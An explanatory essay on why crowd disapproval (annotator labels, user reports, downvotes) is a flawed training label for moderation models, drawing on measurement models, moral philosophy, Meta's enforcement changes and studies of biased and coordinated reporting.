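# Crowd disapproval as a training label for acceptable speech and behaviour

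## What a crowd's disapproval records and what a label claims

Online platforms and AI companies often teach software which speech and behaviour is acceptable by training it on people's reactions. Users report a post, press a downvote or thumbs-down button, or vote to remove something, and paid workers mark comments as toxic or fine. Each recorded negative reaction is a disapproval signal. Engineers use these signals as training data for a program that then handles posts nobody has judged yet. The practice is cheap and works at enormous volume. Its weakness is that people disapprove of things for many reasons besides harm.

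### From a reaction to a decision

A crowd's reactions lead to enforcement in five steps. First, people react to a post. Second, an aggregation rule combines their reactions into one result, for example by counting votes, averaging scores, or triggering once ten users have reported the post. Third, the system stores the result as a label on the post, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Fourth, a model trains on the labelled posts. Fifth, the model classifies new posts, and the platform hides, removes or keeps them accordingly.

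Engineers call the training step supervised classification. The program receives a large set of labelled posts and predicts each label from the text. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the error, and it repeats this until the predictions mostly match the labels. Engineers then test the program on posts they held back, again by comparing its predictions with stored labels. Neither step checks whether the labels are correct, so if the crowd made systematic errors, the program learns to reproduce them and gets a good test score for doing so.

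*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) describes how crowd workers label training text, professional moderators decide what to remove and ordinary users flag content for review. Automated enforcement draws on all of these reactions.

Annotators are people whom researchers pay or recruit to label items. When a system stores only the majority label, the one that most annotators chose, a post that split them looks the same in training as one on which they all agreed. In the HateXplain dataset, annotators sorted posts into hate speech, offensive and normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that they disagreed on 48.7% of its 15,383 training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 67.9% of the posts labelled offensive, 50.5% of those labelled hate speech and 35.5% of those labelled normal. For 405 of the 950 contested test posts, every annotator chose either "hate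 speech" or "offensive", so they agreed that something was wrong and differed over how bad it was, which the majority label does not record.

### One number, several causes

Survey researchers and psychologists have long treated an observed answer as a true value plus error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, carry that idea over to labelling. In the basic version of their model, the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is

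Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

μ_j is the item's true label, and the other three terms are kinds of error. β_j is error from the item, such as when two annotators both mislabel an ambiguous claim that a study "proves" coffee cures depression. ρ_i is error from the annotator, such as when someone without medical knowledge misjudges a claim about vitamin D every time. σ_ijt is error from the moment, such as when a tired annotator knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is but once mislabels a claim about it.

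Asking more people shrinks σ, because momentary slips point in different directions. It does nothing about an error that most of the pool shares. If most annotators dislike a group's opinions, a thousand of them will produce the same tilt as fifty, with more decimal places. There is also the matter of whether μ_j exists. For value-laden tasks such as hate speech detection, Chew and colleagues let the true label differ from annotator to annotator, and they offer a test of whether one shared truth or many individual ones fits a task better. (Their demonstration uses a dataset about logical relations between sentences, so it does not settle the matter for toxicity.)

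For disapproval, the problem looks like this:

P(person *i* disapproves of post *j*) = f(h, d, g, s)

where h is the harm that the person perceives, d is the distance between the post and the person's own views, g is loyalty to a group that the post praises or attacks, and s is what others have already said about it. People who use the stored label read it as though h were the only input. They also tend to read it as harm, when h is only harm as somebody perceived it.

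There is decent evidence that people's demand for removal depends on more than how toxic they find a comment. Chen and Lee compared how different groups judged the same comment, using judgments from 16,221 US respondents on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The predicted probability of wanting a comment removed was 0.33 for women and 0.30 for men. It was 0.39 for Asian respondents and 0.35 for Black respondents, both higher than for White respondents. Yet women and Asian respondents did not perceive more toxicity than their counterparts did, so something else raised their demand for removal. The comparison cannot identify the cause, which might be a lower tolerance for a given amount of toxicity or a different view of what removal is for.

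Group membership and other people's opinions also influence data annotation. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on the subject, including evidence that annotators flag hate speech more readily when it targets their own racial group. Annotators who check a machine's suggested label tend to confirm it if it is plausible, because disagreeing takes more work. Data workers in insecure jobs often give the answer they think the client wants, because a dissenting answer can cost them money.

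### Two posts

Suppose a community has 900 majority-group members and 100 minority-group members. Post A is a coded threat against the minority. Most of the majority miss the code, so only 30% of them disapprove, compared with 90% of the minority. Post B is a peaceful opinion that many in the minority hold but most of the majority detest, so 90% of the majority disapprove, compared with 30% of the minority.

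| | Majority (900) disapproving | Minority (100) disapproving | Everyone (1,000) disapproving | Simple majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, coded threat | 270 (30%) | 90 (90%) | 360 (36%) | keeps it |
| Post B, peaceful opinion | 810 (90%) | 30 (30%) | 840 (84%) | removes it |

The vote gets both posts wrong. Keeping A is missed harm, where the community treats something harmful as acceptable because most judges did not see the harm or did not mind it. Removing B is over-restriction, where something unpopular but harmless is treated as unacceptable. B expresses a legitimate minority view, which here means an opinion, dialect or way of life that most of a crowd dislikes but that breaks no defensible rule against harm. A model trained on many posts like these would learn to allow coded threats and remove peaceful minority opinions, yet it would score very well when tested against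 the same crowd's labels.

Computing the disapproval rate inside each group and treating the two groups alike stops the majority from winning by sheer numbers, but it cannot give the right verdict on both A and B. If the verdict is a function F of the majority's rate and the minority's rate, treating the groups alike means that swapping the rates leaves the verdict unchanged. The verdict on A, F(0.3, 0.9), therefore equals the verdict on B, F(0.9, 0.3). For example, both posts score 60% if the rule averages the two rates, 90% if it takes the higher and 30% if it takes the lower. Whatever the cut-off, the rule keeps both posts or removes both, so it makes exactly one mistake. Bridging, which scores an item by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree with one another, has the same problem if it uses only those two rates.

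Suppose the community can weight the groups differently, giving the majority's disapproval rate weight w and the minority's 1 − w. Post A then scores 0.9 − 0.6w, and post B scores 0.3 + 0.6w. A plain headcount sets w at 0.9, which produces the 36% and 84% in the table. If posts scoring over 50% are removed, the rule removes A and keeps B only when w is at most one third, which makes each minority member count for at least as much as 18 majority members.

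The reweighted rule classifies the first two posts correctly but can fail on a third. Post C might be a peaceful opinion from a majority member that 30% of the majority and 90% of the minority dislike. These are the same rates as post A's, so the rule removes C too. No rule based only on the two rates, however it weights them, can distinguish a threat from a harmless opinion when their rates are the same. The community needs another fact, such as whom the post targets or which written rule it breaks. Giving extra weight to the people a post targets, for example, requires someone to identify them first.

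*ModelCitizens*, a 2025 study of toxicity ratings, compared annotators from the group that a post targets with annotators from outside it. It found both "missed harm", where outsiders fail to recognise harm that the targeted group identifies, and "amplified harm", where outsiders perceive harm in content that the group considers benign. For content targeting Asians, outsiders more often underestimated the harm, as with post A. For content targeting women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish communities, amplified harm was more common, and for Latino, Mexican and Muslim targets the two were closer to balance. So a majority does not always under-react to attacks on a minority. Amplified harm differs somewhat from what happens to post B, since outsiders who overrate an insult on a group's behalf may be well disposed towards that group. Removing the post can still be over-restriction.

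### Harm and dislike

The example assumes that A is harmful and B is not. Philosophers have long argued about what entitles anyone to make that distinction.

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may interfere with conduct that damages other people's interests, but not with conduct that concerns only the person who engages in it. He recognised the confusion in post B, writing that many people regard "as an injury to themselves any conduct which they have a distaste for". He thought a person's feeling for their own opinion and another's offence at their holding it were no more on a par than an owner's desire to keep a purse and a thief's desire to take it. His test case was a country with a Muslim majority that bans pork. The majority's disgust is sincere, but he thought the only tenable objection to the ban was that the public has no business interfering with personal tastes.

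Mill thought people could act on their disapproval. They may avoid someone they find foolish or distasteful, say so, and warn others, but they may not set out to punish a person for faults that hurt nobody else. By this standard, muting or unfollowing whoever wrote post B looks like permitted avoidance, while removing the post for everyone looks much more like a penalty.

Mill also gave a reason to trust majorities, but only on duties to others. On those questions he thought the majority is often wrong but likely to be right more often, because its members "are only required to judge of their own interests", that is, how some conduct would affect them if society allowed it. On how other people should live, he thought the majority as likely to be wrong as right. Post B concerns how other people live and think, so Mill's reason for trusting the majority does not apply. It does not apply to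 post A either. Post A concerns a duty to others, but the 900 majority members are not judging their own interests, because the threat does not target them.

In a 1976 essay on university admissions in The New York Review of Books, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated personal preferences, about what a person gets to enjoy, from external preferences, about what other people should get. Suppose a town can afford a swimming pool or a theatre. Swimmers have a personal preference for the pool. Some people who never swim also want it, because they think the theatre immoral and want it suppressed. Counting their votes makes the theatre-goers' chances depend on how much others respect their way of life. The count still looks fair because everybody counts for one, but Dworkin thought this dependence corrupted the equality that made counting attractive.

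A thumbs-down on post B can express a personal preference ("I would rather not read this"), which a mute button would satisfy, or an external one ("Nobody here should read this"). The button records both as the same click. A platform could offer a button for each, but Dworkin conceded that the two kinds of preference are sometimes impossible to separate. A white student's wish for white classmates is formally about that student's own company, but it often depends on contempt for Black people. Similarly, a majority member's wish for a feed without minority opinions may be partly a preference about what to read and partly a judgment of the people who wrote them.

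In *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, Dworkin turned the point into a proposed right to moral independence, under which nobody should suffer a disadvantage just because officials or fellow citizens think their opinions about how to lead their own lives are ignoble or wrong. A government also violates this right when the justification for a restriction is that most people hold such a view and therefore feel pain or disgust. He stated the right abstractly and left open what happens when it conflicts with other rights.

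A serious reply to this is that offence can itself do harm. Bell (2021), in *John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle and Free Speech*, argues that research unavailable to Mill shows that bigoted speech tangibly harms its targets, so Mill's own principle covers it without a separate rule against offence. But *Bigoted Insults, Harm, and the Intentional Infliction of Pain*, a response to Bell, points out that intolerant people may also be distressed by conduct that deserves protection, severely and lastingly enough to damage their health. If that distress counts as harm, the 810 majority members who object to post B could count as its victims. As the response's title suggests, its test is instead whether a speaker inflicts pain intentionally.

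In *Dignity and Defamation*, his 2009 lectures on hate speech law, Waldron distinguishes harmful speech from speech that only upsets people. He argues that hate speech attacks people's standing as equal members of society and weakens a public good, the assurance that they can live free of fear, discrimination and violence. Merely causing offence does not do that. In *The Harm in Hate Speech*, he says a newspaper cartoon that depicts a religious leader as a terrorist falls on the offence side of the line. His account sorts the example correctly, because post A threatens the minority's assurance while post B leaves the majority's intact. This distinction depends on what each post does and to whom, which the disapproval rates do not record.

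A deeper objection is that it may be impossible to define harm without taking some standpoint. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* entry, defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, and calling a setback "wrongful" depends on a moral view. In *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, Harcourt (1999) argued that the principle had failed through its own success. Chicago neighbourhoods that voted to close their bars talked about house prices and children, not the morality of drinking. Once every side can point to a plausible harm, the argument shifts to which harms are worse, which the principle can't settle.

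Psychologists dispute whether people condemn an act because they perceive harm in it or perceive harm because they already condemn it. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* recounts this dispute and favours the view that perceived harm matters, while treating harm as a perception that varies across people and cultures. If condemnation sometimes comes first, rewording the question from "do you dislike this?" to "is this harmful?" will filter out less dislike than its designers hope. Incentives may make this worse, since Simpson (2018) argues in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* that regulating offence can create more of it by cultivating people's readiness to take offence.

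A and B are still different, but it follows that the label "harmful" always refers to somebody's standard. If a community writes its standard down (no threats against members, for example), people can at least contest it.

### Why ask the crowd at all

The case for crowd signals is good. Billions of people now talk on social media, and no staff of professional judges could read everything they post. Much of the material is also less contentious than posts A and B. Even in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset where one would expect disagreement, annotators agreed on just over half of the training posts.

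Crowds also know things that a central office does not. In the example, 90 of the 100 minority members spot the coded threat. A contractor working from a rulebook in another country might well approve it, and so might a model whose training data did not include the code. The crowd's reactions contain the information, but a simple majority vote discards it, and asking fewer people would not recover it.

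Legitimacy is another reason to use the crowd's judgment. When the crowd doesn't decide what stays up, a company often decides in private. Chen and Lee describe platforms as wielding immense power through pipelines that outsiders cannot inspect, because companies rarely disclose who moderates or how much each person's judgment counts. They also cite research in which users saw moderation as more legitimate when the process was representative. A vote that people can see and join has an obvious advantage over a company's private decision, even when the vote goes against them.

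A crowd's make-up affects who gets protection. Chen and Lee simulated moderation by drawing 20-person teams from their respondents and letting the recorded verdict of one randomly chosen member decide each comment. They then measured how much this reduced the toxicity each group perceived. With a pool matched to the mostly male demographics of Reddit's moderators, perceived toxicity fell by 15.0% for men and 12.1% for women. With a pool matched to the US population, it fell by 14.9% for men and 17.5% for women. Black respondents got the smallest reduction of any racial group in all four realistic pools, including the population-matched one, with reductions between 10.6% and 13.5%. Majority votes produced similar patterns.

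These simulations hold the platform's rules fixed and measure what each group perceives as toxic across all comments, so they do not contradict the finding in *ModelCitizens* that outsiders rated content targeting Black people as more toxic than Black annotators did. But they do limit the argument from legitimacy, because even with a perfectly representative crowd, a small group's protection depends mostly on people outside it.

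## User reports as labels

Chen and Lee could choose who sat on their simulated moderation teams, but a platform that relies on user reports can't choose who files them. Reports come only from people who happened to see a post, objected to it and took the trouble to report it, so the platform gets no information from those who scrolled past.

### What happens after someone presses "report"

The user usually picks a category, such as harassment or spam, and the report joins a queue. By 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had stopped reviewing reports in order of arrival. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes software that groups identical reports and ranks posts for review by how fast they are spreading, how much harm they could do and how likely they are to break a rule. The ranking includes both posts that users report and posts that Meta's own software detects.

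Meta's reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on reported posts. Meta says it made the change because this often meant they spent too much time on minor or clearly permitted material and too little on the worst material.

Many reports never reach a person because software can analyse the post and settle the report by itself. Meta explains that one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system then decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer. When a reviewer decides, Meta uses that decision to train the next version of the software.

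At Meta, then, a report mostly triggers a review, and the reviewer assigns the label. A platform can also use the reports themselves as labels. For example, it could remove any post that 100 people report and record the removal as a violation, without anyone checking the post against a rule. A model trained on those records would learn to predict which posts attract 100 reports.

Using reports to call for review is much safer, but the reports still determine which posts get a careful label. In the earlier example, 360 people disapproved of the coded threat and 840 disapproved of the peaceful opinion. If one in 50 of those people also files a report, the threat gets about 7 reports and the peaceful opinion about 17. If reviewers only have time for posts with ten or more reports, a good reviewer will clear the peaceful opinion, but nobody will look at the threat.

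A developer also needs examples of acceptable posts, and may use posts that nobody reported because there are so many of them. This labels a post as acceptable just because nobody reported it. A coded threat that nobody reported could then enter the training data as an example of acceptable speech.

### Waiting for a report at Meta

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would focus its filters on illegal and high-severity material. For less severe violations, Meta would wait until somebody reported a problem. He said the filters were taking down too much permitted content, but conceded that with the change "we're going to catch less bad stuff". Fortune (2025) reported that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director known for his work on online harassment, was more worried about this change than about the end of Meta's fact-checking programme,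 which got most of the attention. Meta would now wait for a report before acting on bullying, harassment and self-harm, among other things.

Under this policy, a user report is still a request for review, but enforcement now also requires one. This is a problem wherever the audience agrees with the abuse. If 20 like-minded people see an abusive post and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 82% chance that nobody does.

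Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first results. Meta had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and it says it halved its US mistakes by the end of March. Over the same period, the estimated prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Besides waiting for user reports, Meta also switched off faulty filters and required more confidence before removing anything, so these figures can't show the separate effect of waiting for reports.

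Social Media Today rightly points out that a company that removes less will make fewer mistaken removals. It also notes that Meta's proactive detection of bullying, as opposed to detection through user reports, fell by about 20% over three quarters, and concludes that more users are seeing violating posts. That may be true, but the figure describes how Meta found the posts it acted on, not how many people saw bullying.

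Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That could still mean up to hundreds of millions of wrongful removals, because people produce hundreds of billions of items in that time. The figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier estimate of one or two in ten, which was a share of removals, not of all content.

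### What people report

In *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, Enock, Margetts and Bright (2026) ran five preregistered experiments to test how much people's loyalties affect their reports. In each, US participants read a short news excerpt and then a series of mock comments, of which 24 were abusive and 24 mildly critical. The abuse included incitement to violence and dehumanising insults. A typical criticism was that a party focuses on the wrong issues. The researchers asked participants to flag any comments they found offensive and would typically want to report in daily life.

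The comments used the same wording whichever side they attacked. In the first four experiments, each participant saw comments about only one side, either their own (the ingroup) or the opposing one (the outgroup). In the fifth, both kinds appeared in the same feed. The two experiments on abortion used misogynistic abuse of women on either side of the debate. The percentages below are shares of comments that participants flagged.

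| Dispute | Participants | Abuse of own side | Abuse of other side | Criticism of own side | Criticism of other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 316 | 50.5% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Vaccination | 316 | 55.3% | 49.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Human-made climate change | 320 | 56.5% | 48.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Abortion rights, one side per feed | 319 | 65.4% | 53.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
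| Abortion rights, both sides in one feed | 310 | 60.4% | 56.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Overall, participants flagged between 47.1% and 59.6% of the abuse and between 1.3% and 3.5% of the criticism. This supports using reports as labels, because flagging depended much more on whether a comment was abusive (a difference of 46 to 57 percentage points) than on whose side it abused (4 to 12 points).

(The paper's abstract has participants "between 17% and 63% more likely" to flag abuse of their own side. Those numbers match ratios of odds, where the odds are the flagged share divided by the unflagged share. In ordinary probabilities, participants were about 7% to 22% more likely to flag it.)

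For mild criticism, the bias is small in percentage points but large in proportion. Participants flagged criticism of their own side four to nine times as often as criticism of the other side in the first four experiments, and nearly twice as often in the fifth. Mild criticism is also far more common than abuse in most discussions, so even a low flagging rate can produce many reports. If 100 abusive comments and 9,900 mildly critical ones each had one reader, the rates from the political experiment imply that readers would flag about 47 abusive comments and 129 critical ones, so nearly three quarters of the reports would concern speech that breaks no rule.

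The side that showed the bias varied between experiments. In the first, only Republicans showed it, flagging 54.9% of abuse aimed at Republicans and 41.8% of abuse aimed at Democrats, while Democrats treated the two almost alike. In the last, supporters of abortion rights favoured their own side when flagging abuse, and opponents did so when flagging criticism. The gap for abuse was much smaller in this experiment than in the other abortion experiment. Enock and colleagues suggest that seeing both sides under attack may weaken the bias, and that professional moderators, who see abuse of everyone, may be less prone to it, though they did not test moderators.

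The overall flagging rate is probably higher than it would be on real platforms, because the researchers paid their participants and explained the flag button to them. They cite a finding by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, that in 2023 only 20% of internet users had reported the last harmful content they came across.

Whether people report a post seems to depend less on who wrote it than on whom it attacks. In *Who Gets Flagged?*, Feezell, Conroy and colleagues showed 2,500 US panel members four small feeds in July 2021. Each feed contained one inflammatory post, written to provoke without breaking the big platforms' rules. The researchers varied the name and photograph so that the author appeared to be a Black or white man or woman, or had no visible identity. These changes made no significant difference to reporting, and respondents were no more lenient towards authors of their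 own race or gender. Democrats reported all four posts more often than Republicans did, though the researchers had not predicted this before the study. Respondents reported these permitted posts roughly 40% of the time, far more often than Enock's participants flagged mild criticism. So harsh language within the rules can attract almost as many reports as outright abuse.

Some of the difference between parties comes from disagreement about what a platform should remove. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two false headlines each, one in line with their own party's outlook and one with the other's, and told them fact-checkers had found both false. The probability of wanting a headline removed was 0.69 for Democrats and 0.34 for Republicans, and the probability of reporting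 it as harmful was 0.49 for Democrats and 0.27 for Republicans. Respondents still rated the headline as accurate about a fifth of the time, but the gap between the parties remained among those who agreed it was false.

Democrats were also more lenient towards headlines that favoured their own party. Their support for removal was 0.64 for those headlines and 0.75 for headlines that favoured Republicans. Republicans made no such distinction. Enock and colleagues found the reverse for political abuse, which is a reason to distrust any simple account of which party reports in bad faith. Reports are also incomplete even as a record of what people want removed. Among Democrats, support for removing a headline was 20 percentage points higher than willingness to report it.

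A more hopeful finding about hate speech comes from Solomon and colleagues (2024), summarised in Quint et al. (2026): partisans often agree on which hate speech most deserves removal but misjudge each other's priorities. This would be compatible with the results of Appel and colleagues even if both studies had covered the same kind of content, rather than hate speech in one and misinformation in the other. Two people can rank ten posts the same way from worst to least bad and still disagree about whether to remove two of them or six. If this is usual, reports are better evidence of which posts are worse than of how bad a post must be to warrant removal, and a platform would have to decide the latter some other way.

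Interviews suggest that many people who flag content aren't trying to apply the platform's rules. Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, spoke to 25 people who had recently flagged something, most of them from marginalised groups. The interviewees relied on their own sense of right and wrong, and few had consulted the platform's rules. They then chose the menu category closest to their objection. One even "liked" offensive posts, hoping that they would spread, attract more flags and force a review. An aggregation rule would not recognise those likes as disapproval.

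### Counting reports

The simplest way to aggregate reports is to count them and act when the count reaches a threshold. If 1,000,000 people see a popular post and 0.05% of them report it, the post gets 500 reports. If an abusive message goes to 20 people and half of them report it, the message gets 10. A platform that removes content at 100 reports would take down the popular post and leave the abusive message up. Meta's queue does more than count reports, but it also gives priority to posts that are spreading quickly, so the message to 20 people is at a disadvantage there too.

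Dividing reports by views puts the two in the right order, at 50% for the abusive message and 0.05% for the popular post. It creates a new problem with tiny audiences, because one report from two viewers is also 50%. A common remedy is to add some imaginary ordinary viewers to every post. With 100 extra viewers, one of whom reports, the score becomes

score = (reports + 1) / (views + 100)

The abusive message now scores 11/120, or 9.2%, and the post with two viewers scores 2/102, or 2.0%. The popular post still scores 0.05%. A cut-off of 5% flags only the abusive message.

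None of this stops organised reporting. Suppose 300 people have read a peaceful post by someone with a small following and none of them minded it. If 20 accounts then open the post and report it, its score is 21/420, or 5%. Getting the popular post to the same score would take about 52,000 extra accounts. Dividing by views therefore protects people with large audiences fairly well but leaves people with small audiences exposed, and people with unpopular opinions often have small audiences.

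### Mass reporting

Organised reporting of this kind happens. Meisner (2023), in *The weaponization of platform governance*, interviewed social media creators whose opponents had used automated, targeted flagging to get their posts removed or their accounts banned. The creators had few sources of help afterwards, and the attacks restricted their access to the platform's own support. One person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues described friends and co-workers who had lost their accounts after hateful users all reported them for spam or another invented offence. Another recalled groups of trolls on Reddit banding together against people they thought did not belong. Nobody in that study admitted to misusing flags. Interviews like these show that mass reporting sometimes works, but not how often people attempt it or how often it fails.

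In December 2021, Twitter (now X) acknowledged that it had received a large number of coordinated, malicious reports and that its enforcement teams had made errors in response. It had just banned users from posting photographs and videos of private individuals without their consent. Far-right activists encouraged one another to use the new rule against researchers and journalists who monitor extremists, and Twitter suspended some of those accounts. By the company's account, the reports prompted reviews in which its staff made mistakes, rather than triggering suspensions automatically once they reached a certain number.

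### Weighting reporters, linking accounts and reviewing by hand

One defence is to give more weight to people whose past reports were accurate. Suppose a reporter flags a share *p* of the rule-breaking posts they see and a share *q* of the harmless ones. A report from that person multiplies the odds that the post breaks a rule by *p*/*q*. If one post in 100 breaks a rule, the odds start at 1 to 99, and after several independent reports they are

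odds = (1/99) × (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × …

A report from a careful user who flags 50% of rule-breaking posts and 1% of harmless ones multiplies the odds of a violation by 50. If 1% of posts break the rules, two independent reports from such users raise the probability of a violation to 96%. A report from a user who flags 50% of rule-breaking posts and 25% of harmless ones only doubles the odds, so it takes eleven of them to pass 95%.

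In Enock's political experiment, readers flagged 50.5% of the abuse and 2.0% of the criticism aimed at their own side, a ratio of about 25 to 1. For the other side, they flagged 43.8% and 0.5%, a ratio of about 88 to 1. A report was therefore stronger evidence of abuse when it came from someone outside the group under attack, and this held in all five experiments. The exact ratios are unreliable because they rest on a handful of flagged criticisms. The abuse was also explicit enough for anyone to recognise, unlike the coded threat.

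A platform that weights users' reports by their past accuracy would naturally judge that accuracy against its own earlier decisions. If reviewers don't recognise a coded threat against a minority, they reject reports from members of that minority, whose later reports then count for less. Systems that weight raters by their agreement with a collective outcome have a related weakness. An attacker can also earn a good record by reporting obvious spam for a few weeks.

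People who report diligently also differ from the general public. Quint et al. surveyed 699 people who had reported possibly illegal content through REspect!, a German organisation whose reports platforms must prioritise because it has "trusted flagger" status under EU law. These reporters were more often men than women, highly educated, very active politically and much further to the left than the German public. They also put more emphasis on protection from harm relative to free speech. Many seem to have acted for others, since 39% had reported content about groups they did not belong to and only 18% had reported content that attacked them personally. The survey relied on volunteers, which probably exaggerates how engaged reporters are. Still, a platform that gives extra weight to experienced reporters may well be favouring people with a particular outlook, even if they are all sincere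 and accurate. Privileged channels also attract attackers. Opponents targeted the REspect! portal during the study, and the researchers had to discard 156 fake responses.

The formula above assumes that reporters act independently. A hundred accounts with a factor of only 2 each would produce near-certainty, but if one person runs them all, their reports should count as one. Platforms can therefore look for accounts that share a device, or that repeatedly report the same targets within minutes of each other, and discount them as a group.

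Honest people also coordinate their reports. One interviewee told Zhang and colleagues that a friend had asked a group chat to help report a post that upset her. The researchers also mention two fan campaigns from earlier research. Fans of Chinese celebrities coordinated on Weibo to get criticism of their idols taken down, and Taylor Swift's fans reported pornographic deepfakes of her on X. The two campaigns might look much the same in a log of reports.

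Automatic protections against suspicious bursts of activity can also penalise the wrong people. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, describes how Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action in October 2026. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, and a day later blamed a software tool that had been reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. Neither explanation involved user reports, but a protest movement on its busiest day will naturally show some of the signs that such systems detect. For user reports, a sensible compromise is to treat a linked cluster as one request for review, which keeps the information in the reports but removes the advantage of filing many.

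Much therefore depends on the review. A reviewer who compares the post with a written rule can reject 10,000 false reports as easily as one, at least if the rule is clear and there is time to read the context. Twitter's reviewers were applying a rule only days old to images whose meaning depended on who was in them and why.

Human reviewers are also becoming scarcer. Wallace cites Financial Times reporting that large language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), users can still report content, and people still make the final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta says its models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. But employees have told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and that users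 find it harder than before to get a wrong decision fixed. Dupré (2026) recounts their claims in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

A model has advantages in handling mass reporting. It doesn't tire, however many reports arrive, and a platform can hide the number of reports from it so that the number can't affect its decision. But if it misreads a dialect or a reclaimed slur, it is likely to do so every time an attacker reports a post that uses one. Meta's averages don't show which effect is bigger, because attacks on a single account are a small part of ordinary traffic. Platforms could find out by giving their reviewers, human or machine, the same permitted posts with and without a hundred false reports attached, and comparing the decisions.

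## Downvotes, pile-ons and their effect on later speech

A downvote comes with no reason attached, whereas someone who reports a post picks a category from a menu. According to Pew Research Center (2016), Reddit users may downvote a comment because they dislike it or think it is off-topic, irrelevant, false, unkind or out of step with the rules of conversation. Engadget's *Twitter's 'downvote' button test begins rolling out globally* reports that Twitter tested a downvote button on replies and found that most people who pressed it thought the reply was offensive, irrelevant or both. A platform that wants to hide offensive replies needs to know which of these reasons was behind a downvote.

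### One button for several complaints

Suppose 40 people downvote a cake recipe in a political forum, and another 40 downvote the peaceful opinion from the earlier example. The platform stores the same number for both, so a model trained on these numbers treats irrelevance and unpopularity as the same fault. Separate buttons for "irrelevant" and "disagree" would help, but they have problems of their own.

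Reddit scores a post by subtracting its downvotes from its upvotes, which loses information. A post with 50 upvotes and 45 downvotes scores the same as one with five upvotes and no downvotes, as Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) point out in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*. They preferred the share of votes that are upvotes, but that is also a poor guide to quality. When they had crowd workers rate 171 news-site comments as good or bad from the text alone, the upvote share explained only 12% of the variation in the ratings.

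The meaning of a vote also depends on the community and the voter, as *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019) notes. The subreddit r/unpopularopinion asks members to vote differently from the rest of Reddit, so that unpopular opinions rise. In *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019), a member complains that people there still upvote opinions they agree with. Many never see the reminder of the voting rules because Reddit's mobile app and redesigned site don't show it. Popular posts also reach Reddit's front page, where outsiders vote on them out of habit. Downvotes still seem to keep out the most extreme posts, such as a joke proposal to murder children.

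A pile-on happens when many people react negatively because they have seen others do so. Unlike mass reporting, it needs no organiser. One person downvotes a comment, the next reader sees the negative score and judges the comment less charitably, and the score keeps falling. A comment with 200 downvotes may therefore have received only a handful of independent judgments, with the other downvotes being largely imitation.

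### When a majority is reliable

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that explains much of the appeal of large votes. Suppose an odd number of people, *n*, vote on a question that has a right answer. Each is right with probability *p*, and they make their mistakes independently. The probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

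where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. If *p* is 0.6, one voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters about 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%. If *p* is 0.4, the same three figures are 40%, 25% and 2%. So a bigger crowd helps only if its members are better than chance, and otherwise it makes the wrong answer more certain.

In the earlier example, only 36% of the community disapprove of the coded threat. A member picked at random is therefore right 36% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 such members is right less than 1% of the time.

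Independence matters just as much. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* votes has a variance of (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r), where σ² is the variance of one vote. The average of *m* independent votes has a variance of σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the effective sample size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 voters and a correlation of just 0.05, *m* is 19.6, so the crowd carries about as much information as 20 independent voters. The first 100 voters are already worth 17. Adding voters can never take *m* above 1/*r*, so a million of them would still be worth only 20. (The correlation that matters is between errors. Two careful readers who both recognise a threat agree because they are both right, and that does no damage.)

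The effective sample size measures only random error. Going from 20 independent voters to 1,000 cuts the typical random error in a disapproval rate from about 11 percentage points to 1.6, but, as with annotators, it does not reduce any bias that most voters share.

Cheng and colleagues found signs that real voters did not vote independently of one another. On CNN's website, people who downvoted the same post were likely to have voted on each other's posts in the previous month. On Breitbart and two entertainment sites, upvoters also seemed to come from tight groups. The groups were probably not pursuing personal vendettas, because the people who voted on an author's posts changed a great deal from one post to the next.

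### Experiments with planted votes

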